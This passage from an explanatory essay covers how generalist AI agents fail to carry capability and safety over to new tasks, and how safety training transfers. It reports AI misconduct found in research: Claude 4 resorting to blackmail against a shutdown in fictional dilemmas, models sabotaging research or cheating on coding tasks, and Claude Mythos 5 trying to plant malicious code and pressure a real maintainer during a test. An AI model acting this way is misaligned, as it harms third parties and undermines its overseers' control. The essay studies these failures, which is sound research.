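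A model's results on rated questions are also used to estimate its ability level on each scale. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Zhou and colleagues made their forecasts with a statistical model trained to estimate the chance of success from the 19 ratings.

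They scored the forecasts for 15 language models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table's averages give more weight to the more accurate language models. To test the forecasts on new tasks or benchmarks, the researchers left those out of the forecaster's training data.

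| Basis for the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A model's average accuracy, by contrast, cannot predict which questions it will get wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. The forecasts from the scales were also well calibrated. Forecast and actual success rates differed by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the forecasts rank the two incorrectly about a quarter of the time. The forecasts were therefore better at estimating how often a model would fail on a new benchmark than at predicting which questions it would fail.

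These results weaken the argument considerably, because a small sample of tasks can support useful forecasts about others. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose small subsets of questions for cheaper evaluations. But Zhou and colleagues' forecasts got worse on less familiar questions, and more so for some of the stronger models. For OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that their collection has too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

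That problem has probably grown, since current models are far more capable than any of the 15. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The forecasts also concern single questions, while an agent that works for hours can fail through an early mistake that no rating of the original request would reveal.

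Users have less information than Zhou and colleagues' forecaster did. They tend to judge difficulty by human standards, so they expect a model that can solve university mathematics to be able to add. Zhou and colleagues note that language models could solve very hard mathematics problems and still fail at some basic arithmetic. Users don't anticipate this kind of failure, but it isn't evidence of interference, because a model trained only on mathematics might have the same weakness.

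### Shared abilities and the failures of specialists

The ability scales also suggest that a generalist might be easier to predict than a set of specialists. If one network uses the same reasoning ability for mathematics, law and programming, its results in two of these areas are evidence about the third. Separately trained specialists have no such connection, so each needs its own evaluation. One score is more useful for forecasting another when the set of tests reveals fewer independent differences between models, that is, when its effective dimensionality is lower.

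Joint training could strengthen or weaken this connection between scores. When RL on mathematics improves science, as it did in *To Mix or To Merge*, the two scores rise together. When training on one domain damages another, a high score in the first becomes a misleading sign of performance in the second. Zhou and colleagues' results can't show which effect is larger, because all 15 models are generalists. A direct test would train one joint model and a set of specialists on the same tasks, predict half of the scores from the other half in each case, and compare the prediction errors.

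Specialists can also fail unexpectedly. The Toyota team's single-task robot controllers did worse relative to the fine-tuned broad model when conditions changed, so tests under normal conditions alone would have overstated their reliability. One advantage of a specialist is that its users know what it is for. Nobody expects a chess program to give medical advice, but a generalist will attempt almost anything, often without any sign that a request is outside its competence.

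### Changes of task within a conversation

A language model can also do worse at a task because of what came earlier in the conversation. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 changes of task in text conversations and found that many significantly lowered performance. *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) extended the work to images. It gave four models one, three or five solved examples of one task, followed by a question from another, and compared the results with those after the same number of examples from the question's own task.

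Switching from text to images lowered performance much more than switching from images to text. Performance on image questions was 19% to 43% lower after five text examples, depending on the model, while performance on text questions was only 1% to 8% lower after five image examples. Even a single text example lowered performance on image questions by 13% to 20%. Changing the kind of reasoning required did not clearly lower performance.

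Part of the loss comes from the format of the answers. After multiple-choice questions about mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini answered a question about a picture with "Yes, the leaves are large" where the scoring expected "yes". Its average answer to such questions grew from 1.7 words to 3.7. The comparison also exaggerates the harm, because the baseline includes five examples of the right task, which show the model what kind of answer to give. Part of the gap therefore comes from lacking those examples. Gupta and colleagues compared with an empty conversation instead, and still found losses.

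Both papers call the effect "task interference", but it differs from interference during training. The model's parameters stay the same throughout the conversation, so the earlier examples can't have damaged any skill. Asking the same question in a new conversation should remove the effect. If the model still fails there, the cause may be negative transfer.

Interference from switching tasks within a conversation makes a generalist harder to evaluate. Kawarada and colleagues' six datasets allow 30 switches from one task to another, and a benchmark that starts every question in a new conversation tests none of them. A specialist with only one task never has to switch. But the four models tested were fairly small, the conversations were short, and an operator can avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for each task.

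### Uneven skill with an unknown cause

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier", a common phrase for the uneven abilities of AI systems. The company estimated how often its coding agents completed research work without human help between August and mid-October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code that runs models and serves them to users.

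This 54-point gap does not by itself show interference. Serving code may be harder to write, or the agents may have seen fewer examples of it. Researchers may also give agents their routine monitoring jobs but only their most difficult serving problems. Without the score of a specialist trained only to write serving code, we can't tell whether the agents' 25% reflects positive or negative transfer.

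On work that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents improved.

The agents are still predictable in some sense despite the gap. A researcher who knows both rates can anticipate where an agent is likely to fail, and so can let it watch a training run but closely review its serving code. The danger is greater for someone who knows only the average.

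### Updates that damage other tasks

Even a well-tested generalist can become unpredictable when its developer updates it. An update is further training, so any lost skill is forgetting rather than negative transfer, but shared parameters make both possible. In GEA, the agent for robots, games and phones, RL on three domains lowered the Atari score while the average across tasks outside the RL training rose slightly. A developer who checked only that average would have missed the drop on Atari.

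The pairs of vision tasks show that an average can easily hide a loss, although they compare separate networks rather than versions of one model. In Standley and colleagues' larger network, joint training improved performance by an average of 13.5% relative to the half-size specialists. A few very large gains accounted for most of that average, and the median effect was only about 1.5%. Eight of the 20 effects were negative, and performance on surface normals fell by an average of 4.1%.

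Retesting a sample of tasks may miss the damage. If an update harms 5% of an agent's tasks and the developer retests 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are unharmed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 60 tasks it drops to about 5%. Focusing on tasks similar to the update's target would help if the damage were always to similar tasks, but the evidence on similarity gives little reason to expect that.

Small losses are also hard to tell from noise. On a test with 100 questions and a success rate of about 80%, each score has a standard error of four points. If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so a real drop of four points would usually go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions in each set, that error falls to 1.8 points. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the noise further, because they will get many of the same questions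 right or wrong.

Separate specialists have a clear advantage in predictability. If they share no parameters, an update to the coding specialist can't change how the translation specialist behaves, so the old test results for translation remain valid. Every update to a generalist puts all its earlier test results in some doubt, including those for tasks the developer didn't intend to change.

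## Why safe behaviour can be harder to generalise than competence

Even if a generalist agent never changes after testing, people will give it tasks that neither its training nor its tests included. It may do such a task competently but unsafely. For example, it might enter a customer's details correctly but save them without the warning it learned to give on other forms. How likely this is depends partly on whether safety is a separate task or a condition on how the agent does every task.

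### Safety as a task and safety as a condition

A developer can treat safety as a task with its own inputs, such as harmful requests, and its own measure of success, such as the share of those requests the agent refuses. The developer can then give safety a weight in joint training and measure negative transfer on it, as with any other task. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety this way, as an earlier skill that a language model should keep while it learns new ones.

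Safety is a condition on work that has some other purpose. An agent that sets up accounts for new employees can leak a password, even though the task isn't about safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart tested for this kind of failure in 12 routine tasks, including employee onboarding.

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built this second view into a score for agents that use websites. Their benchmark attaches rules to each of 375 tasks, such as asking the user before deleting a record. An agent gets credit only if it completes the task and breaks none of the rules:

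CuP = (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

CuP stands for "completion under policy" and T is the number of tasks. Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, Vₜ is the number of rules it breaks, and the last factor is 1 only when Vₜ is zero. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Those agents were far weaker than current ones and the percentages are out of date, but a developer who measured only completion would have missed the violations.

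An agent that has learned to refuse harmful requests can give much the same refusal to any new request it recognises as harmful. When safety is a condition, the safe action changes with the task. In a customer-records system, entering a 60% chance of closing a deal is fine while the deal is under negotiation, but calls for a warning if the deal is already marked as won. The same rule applies in both cases, but the agent has to work out what it requires in each.

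### A linear model of safe control

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes safety inherently harder to generalise than competence. They distinguish two parts of safety. Risk avoidance means staying out of situations known to be dangerous, such as restricted airspace. Risk handling means coping with problems when they occur, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message. Their theorem covers only risk handling, but their experiments cover both.

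The theorem concerns a simple system whose state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, changes by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here xₜ is the state, uₜ the agent's action and wₜ an external disturbance. The matrix A determines how much of the state carries over to the next step, B how actions affect it, and D how disturbances enter. The size of A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a state. This factor is below 1, so deviations die out even if the agent does nothing.

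The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalises deviations of the state x from zero and control effort u. Q sets how much each deviation matters and differs between tasks, while R stays fixed. The best policy multiplies the state by a matrix K, called the controller, so an agent that can do every task has learned the map from Q to K.

One such map, the unsafe controller K_unsafe(Q), achieves the highest average reward when disturbances are random with mean zero. The other, the safe controller K_safe(Q), achieves the highest reward under the worst possible disturbances of limited total energy, a property control theorists call H∞-robustness.

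Slutzky and colleagues compare the maps by their Lipschitz constants. A map's Lipschitz constant is its greatest steepness, or the most that the controller can change per unit of change in the task:

Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where the supremum, sup, is taken over all pairs of different tasks. Suppose the closest training task is 0.05 away from a new one. If the Lipschitz constant is 0.1, the right controller for the new task differs from the known one by at most 0.005. If the constant is 1.1, it may differ by 0.055, so the known example is a much weaker guide.

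When a system's state is a single number, the formulas in the paper's appendix are simple enough to work out by hand. Let A = 0.1 and B = D = R = 1. The task is then one number q between 0 and 1, and the controller is a number −k, where k is the strength of the correction.

| Penalty on deviations, q | Unsafe controller's strength | Safe controller's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
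| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

Nine-tenths of any deviation disappears at the next step on its own. If disturbances are random, correcting the remaining tenth is rarely worth the effort, so the unsafe controller strengthens slowly as q rises. In the worst case, the disturbances all push the same way and the remainders add up, so the safe controller strengthens quickly and already cancels the whole remainder at q = 0.09. Its strength rises with q at a maximum slope of 1.11, which is 11 times the unsafe controller's maximum of 0.101.

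### The theorem and its limits

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on this ratio for systems with any number of dimensions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_unsafe)

‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some action takes little effort. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the same direction of the state persists longest, responds most to actions and takes the least effort to control.

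The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Stability margin.** Deviations die out fast enough: ‖A‖ < 1 − 1 / (1 + 1/(√2 + √2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).
- **Symmetric commutativity.** A, B, D and R are symmetric, and the order in which one multiplies them makes no difference. For suitable tasks, the system then splits into separate one-dimensional problems like the one above.
- **Alignment regularity.** In at least one of the directions that determine α, some of the state carries over and disturbances have an effect.

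If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.1 it is 1.67, so the safe map is at least 1.67 times as steep as the unsafe one. At ‖A‖ = 0.25 it is 0.67, so the safe map could be steeper or flatter. The stability margin allows ‖A‖ up to about 0.26 in this case, but the bound guarantees a steeper safe map only when ‖A‖ is below 0.167.

The effect can be present even when the bound is uninformative. In one dimension the exact ratio is (1 + A)/A, which is 11 at A = 0.1 and still 5 at A = 0.25. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio in random systems with four and eight dimensions by taking the steepest pair among thousands of sampled tasks. The safe map was consistently steeper, even in systems that broke the assumptions.

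The paper emphasises that the coefficient can be arbitrarily large. Since α is at most 1 and the bracket is at least 2, this can happen only as ‖A‖ approaches zero. In one dimension with A = 0.01, the safe map is 101 times as steep as the unsafe one, but its slope is only 1.01, slightly less than before. The ratio grows because the unsafe map becomes almost flat, while the safe map gets no harder to learn. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a safety requirement can make the map steeper, but the size of the ratio is a poor measure of how hard safety is in absolute terms.

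### Learning from safe and unsafe teachers

To test whether steepness leads to worse generalisation, Slutzky and colleagues trained student agents to imitate one of two teachers, one that did each task safely and one that ignored safety. They then gave the students new tasks and measured how far each student's actions were from what its teacher would have done.

In the ten-dimensional linear system, the students were small neural networks. Some directly learned the controller for each of 64,000 tasks, while others learned from examples of states and actions in 800 tasks.

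In the second setting, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another prepared for the worst possible push of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight. The students saw flights to 30 targets and then had to imitate flights to 10 others.

The third used a modified version of Levy and colleagues' customer-records tasks, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal data and to warn about a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The student was a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 24 kinds of task and tested on six others.

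| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, learning controllers | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| | Unsafe | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Linear system, learning from examples | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, handling pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
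| | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between student and teacher, relative to the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000, so an error of 100 is 1%. For customer records, it is the percentage of actions that didn't match the teacher's exactly. Errors on training tasks were measured on states or attempts the students hadn't seen, except where students learned controllers directly.

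In every setting, students of the safe teachers imitated their teachers as well as or better than students of the unsafe teacher did on the training tasks, or nearly so, but considerably worse on new tasks. In the customer-records setting, which is the most relevant to current agents, the student did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones when there were no safety rules, but its error was more than nine percentage points higher on new tasks when there were. A developer who saw only that ordinary competence carried over to new tasks would have been too confident about safety.

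The gap varies greatly. In the linear system it is around a hundredfold, and it remained large with 15 and 20 dimensions. Some of it may be an artefact, because the researchers found the safe controllers by an approximate numerical search, and errors in that search would also make the controllers look erratic from task to task. For the quadcopter, the typical deviation from the teacher's action was 12% to 14% with safe teachers and 5% with the unsafe one. These teachers were neural networks, and the safe ones trained for up to five times as long on a more complicated objective, so part of the difficulty may come from quirks of those particular networks.

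### From steepness to failure

The Lipschitz constant measures a map's greatest steepness, so it can exaggerate how hard the map is to learn. A single pair of points can make it arbitrarily high even if the map is nearly constant elsewhere (*Functions with average smoothness*, 2020). *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (2023) describes measures of average steepness that can be far lower than the Lipschitz constant and still bound the prediction error.

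The one-dimensional example has this problem. The safe controller changes only below q = 0.09 and is flat from there to 1. If the tasks are spread evenly, its average slope is about twice that of the unsafe controller, not 11 times. On most of the tasks, the safe map is easier to learn. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the claim that students generalise poorly from safe teachers.

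But the experiments measure imitation error rather than harm. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can get, which would make rewards hard to compare. However, a quadcopter that deviates from its teacher by 1% can clip a cube while one that deviates by 12% avoids them all.

Exact matching is an especially crude measure for customer records, because it counts a warning as an error if the wording differs from the teacher's. The safe demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe ones 2,349. Suppose the 324 extra actions, 12% of the safe total, were all warnings, and the student matched the other actions equally well under both teachers. Then it failed to match about a fifth of the warnings on familiar tasks and about nine-tenths on new ones. These failures would be alarming if the student had given no warning, but much less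 so if it had given the right warning in different words. The benchmark can automatically check whether an agent breaks the rules, so counting violations on the new tasks would help show which happened.

The students also lacked information that a deployed agent might have. The quadcopter's input contained its state and its target but not the positions of the cubes, and the Llama model never saw the seven rules. Each had to infer the safety requirement from demonstrations. The researchers could easily find a safe controller for most new linear tasks because they knew the requirement and could solve for the controller. An agent that knows the rule and can reason about it may likewise find safe actions easily, even if the map from task to safe action is complex for a learner that fills in gaps between examples.

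*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns the requirement instead of the actions. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning up. The method infers that behaviour is forbidden if it would have earned an expert more reward but the expert never did it. It alternates between finding the best policy for each task under its current estimate of what is forbidden and revising that estimate to better separate those policies from the experts' behaviour.

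With demonstrations of only one task, this method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do. Demonstrations of other tasks show that some of those actions are harmless, so training on more tasks gives a more accurate constraint. The robot can then plan for a new task within that constraint without a safe demonstration of that task. The method requires a known reward for every task and a constraint that all the tasks share, so it suits avoiding broken plates better than following the seven customer-records rules. As a related remedy, Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them.

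Their experiments cover only imitation, so they don't show whether an agent that learns from its own attempts would generalise better. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap with reinforcement learning. They trained policies to manage simulated diabetes within safety limits, and policies that met the limits in training often broke them on new patients. A new patient is a smaller change than a new task, but these failures suggest that imitation isn't the only cause of the gap. Adding a shield, a separate component that predicts each action's effects and blocks unsafe actions, largely restored safety, which supports keeping the safety requirement separate from the policy.

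Model size is another reason for caution, because a model with one billion parameters may copy a warning without learning the rule behind it, while a much larger model could infer the rule from a few examples. Other training methods also provide contrary evidence. For example, *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning made language models safer planners in several robotics domains.

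### Failed generalisation and negative transfer

The students' failures on new tasks are not negative transfer. A specialist trained on one of these tasks would probably do better, but only because it had seen demonstrations that the generalist hadn't. The low errors on training tasks are also no evidence that the tasks interfered with one another.

The two problems are still alike in that good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another. A steep map, where similar tasks need quite different safe actions, could also contribute to both. A network that treats two such tasks alike will generalise badly from one to the other, and when it trains on both, their gradients may conflict. The students could fit all their tasks because they had few enough of them or enough capacity, but an agent with thousands of tasks and many rules may not be able to.

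Failed generalisation and interference call for different remedies. Adding more kinds of task to safety training should reduce failed generalisation, since a new task will then tend to be closer to a familiar one, but it could make interference worse. To tell which problem a generalist has, a developer can add safe demonstrations of the failed task to its joint training and train a specialist of the same size on the same demonstrations. If the generalist then matches the specialist, the problem was failed generalisation. If it still falls short, the other tasks are probably interfering.

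## When safety training on some tasks reaches others

The only language model in Slutzky and colleagues' experiments was small, and it had to infer the safety rules from demonstrations. Larger models with other kinds of training have sometimes behaved safely on tasks quite unlike those in their safety training. Safety transfer occurs when safe behaviour appears on tasks where nobody trained it. One measures it by comparing a model that had the safety training with the same model without it, so transfer can be positive on a task even if a model trained for safety on that task would be safer.

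One of the best-documented attempts to improve safety transfer followed a 2025 report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, that models from several developers misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an agent reading a company's email learns that the company will soon shut it down and finds evidence that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, resorted to blackmail.

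### The gap in Claude 4's training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour:

1. The safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Training for other purposes, such as coding, had a harmful side effect.
3. The safety training didn't cover this kind of situation, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

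Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved in the dilemmas largely because of a gap in its safety training. This would be a failure to generalise, whereas a harmful side effect of coding practice would resemble interference between tasks. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat without tools, but in the dilemmas the model had to act by reading and sending email. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as such stories often do, with an AI that turns on people.

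Some evidence for this comes from changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Safety training may have tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, so that the behaviour only partly carried over when the model played another character. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so this can't be the whole explanation.

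Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour even when the later training stayed the same, which suggests that habits from pretraining mattered. Reinforcement learning on safety tasks also improved behaviour, whereas it should have made behaviour worse if those tasks had been rewarding misconduct.

The evidence against a side effect of coding or other training is weaker. The reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so it couldn't reveal damage from other kinds of task. We also can't infer the cause from the remedy's success, because extra safety training could make up for damage done by other training. A direct test would train the same model with and without the coding and other capability data, keep the safety data fixed, and compare the two versions on the dilemmas. Until someone does that, a gap in coverage is the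 most plausible explanation, but interference may have contributed.

### Test-like examples and advice to users

The obvious remedy, training on scenarios like the test, had surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept only responses in which the AI refused. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after this training, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

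| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers elicited the ethical reasoning by adding instructions when generating the responses, such as to be open and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The model still declined to misbehave in every example, but it now explained why. This reasoning was in the visible response, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking step.

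The plain examples may have done so little partly because the model already behaved well in most attempts. Training it on its own good responses would then mainly teach it to do what it usually did, without preparing it for the cases where it went wrong. The responses with reasoning also differed in more than their reasoning, because the added instructions described a cautious, transparent character that may have influenced the whole response.

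In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

The quality of the advice mattered far more than the change from acting to advising. Claude drafted each reply and then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

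The model trained on the advice data also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour among the models compared on a broader automated assessment. This result is more important because a model can do well on a test by learning features peculiar to it. Anthropic trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

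Training on text other than chat transcripts can help too. After training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

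The team also made a small change to the safety tasks used in reinforcement learning. The original tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with few or no developer instructions. The team kept the requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied developer instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas still improved faster. The effect was small but significant, and the instructions may have contributed as much as the tools, since the team changed both together.

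### Good conduct learned in one domain

OpenAI tested safety transfer on a much wider range of evaluations. Given evidence that misconduct learned in one domain can spread to others, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* whether good conduct spreads the same way. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into conversations in 12 domains. A conversation might require the model being tested to help someone stop a medication safely, or to plan a risky software update in stages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

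The researchers then trained two models with the same amount of compute. One was trained only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data, and for the other they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations. They compared the models on 53 evaluations that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, including tests of deception, cheating on tasks, and health advice.

The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of the 53 measures, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. It improved on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents use tools to carry out harmful requests, and on a test of deceptive tool use, though the new conversations didn't reward good conduct in tool use. This is strong evidence of safety transfer, but the three significant declines show that transfer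 can be negative on some measures even when most improve.

A stricter experiment limited the new conversations to health. The resulting model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The paper's introduction describes all 17 as outside health, although a later passage implies that some concerned medical safety. The table, in which higher scores are better, shows four that were clearly unrelated to health.

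| Evaluation | Standard model | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The first three differences are significant and the last is not. The coding result is the most striking, because it is hard to see how practice at giving careful medical advice would directly teach a model not to cheat at programming. Transfer also worked in the other direction, since the model still improved on health evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues removed health and science from the new conversations.

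To test whether the conversations themselves were responsible, another experiment used the same 5% of data but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model was not significantly better than the standard one on any of 10 representative evaluations, while the original version was significantly better on seven. The improvement therefore depended on rewarding the model for handling difficult situations well, not just on exposing it to them.

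It also became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Many of the evaluations reward refusal, so the extra refusals could account for some of the gains. But on questions that neither model refused, the new model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. Its scores in science, mathematics and programming didn't fall, so the safety data caused no measurable negative transfer there.

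### Weakly related evaluations

Despite such broad gains, one test may not be enough to measure a model's safety. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the scores of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, though this is more than chance would produce. At that level, a model's rank on one evaluation accounts for about 1% of the variation in its rank on another. Some pairs of evaluations were much more closely related.

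The weak correlation is compatible with the broad gains. Suppose each evaluation score is the sum of a tendency that affects all the evaluations and influences specific to that evaluation. A correlation of 0.107 then means that the shared tendency accounts for 10.7% of the variation in each score. Raising the tendency by one standard deviation raises every score by √0.107, or about 0.33, standard deviations. Training that raised it by two standard deviations would therefore improve every score by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, even though existing models' scores on different evaluations are almost unrelated.

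The real structure is probably more complicated, and the correlations come from one company's models. But the calculation shows why good safety transfer doesn't make narrow testing safe. A developer may improve many kinds of behaviour at once and still learn very little about deceptive tool use from a test of medical honesty.

### Dilemmas that a model writes for itself

In the Anthropic and OpenAI experiments, people chose much of what the models learned from. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model do more of this itself. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, a document describing how it should behave and a short list of domains and possible dangers. From these, the model wrote 14,274 practice problems, each with marking criteria. The problems came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. The model then answered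 the problems, judged its answers and trained on the results.

Each training example was a single message and a single reply, but behaviour also improved in tasks with tools and many steps. On the Agentic Misalignment test, which uses Anthropic's blackmail scenario and similar ones, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning. On AgentHarm, the harm score fell from 22.6 to about 15 with either method, while performance on harmless tasks stayed the same.

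Most of the improvement on the Agentic Misalignment test was possible without the marking criteria or the paired problems. A simpler method, in which the model answered plainer prompts with the document in view and was then trained on its answers, reduced its score to 11.6%.

Training with a poorly chosen reward could also make the model less safe. During reinforcement learning, the model judged each answer in two ways. The first score, R_rubric, was the share of the problem's own marking criteria that the answer met, and the other, R_spec, was the share of the document's eight sections that it followed. The total reward was their product:

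R = R_rubric × R_spec

An answer that met three of four criteria and followed six of eight sections would score 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. When Zhang and colleagues used only the score for following the document, the AgentHarm score rose from 22.6 before training to 26.7, where higher is worse. When they used only the marking criteria, the AgentHarm score fell to 16.1 but Agentic Misalignment hardly changed. The document score may have done badly on AgentHarm because the document's goals include helpfulness as well as safety, and its broad principles give little guidance about when a particular request is harmful. A developer who tested only one kind of harm could have chosen a reward that failed on the other.

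The improvement also depended on the model thinking before it acted. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues turned off its thinking during testing. Lower is better in all columns except the last two, which show performance on harmless tasks.

| Model | Agentic Misalignment, thinking | Without | AgentHarm, thinking | Without | Harmless tasks, thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
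| Original | 79.1 | 84.0 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 38.4 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 32.5 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

When the trained models responded without thinking first, they misbehaved several times as often in the Agentic Misalignment dilemmas as when they did think, though still less than half as often as the original model. Their training had taught them, in part, a habit of working out how their principles applied to a new situation. Slutzky and colleagues' customer-records model had no stated principles to apply, which may be part of why it generalised so much worse.

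### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Safety training can also affect what a model says about a task without affecting what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and with safeguards against misuse switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

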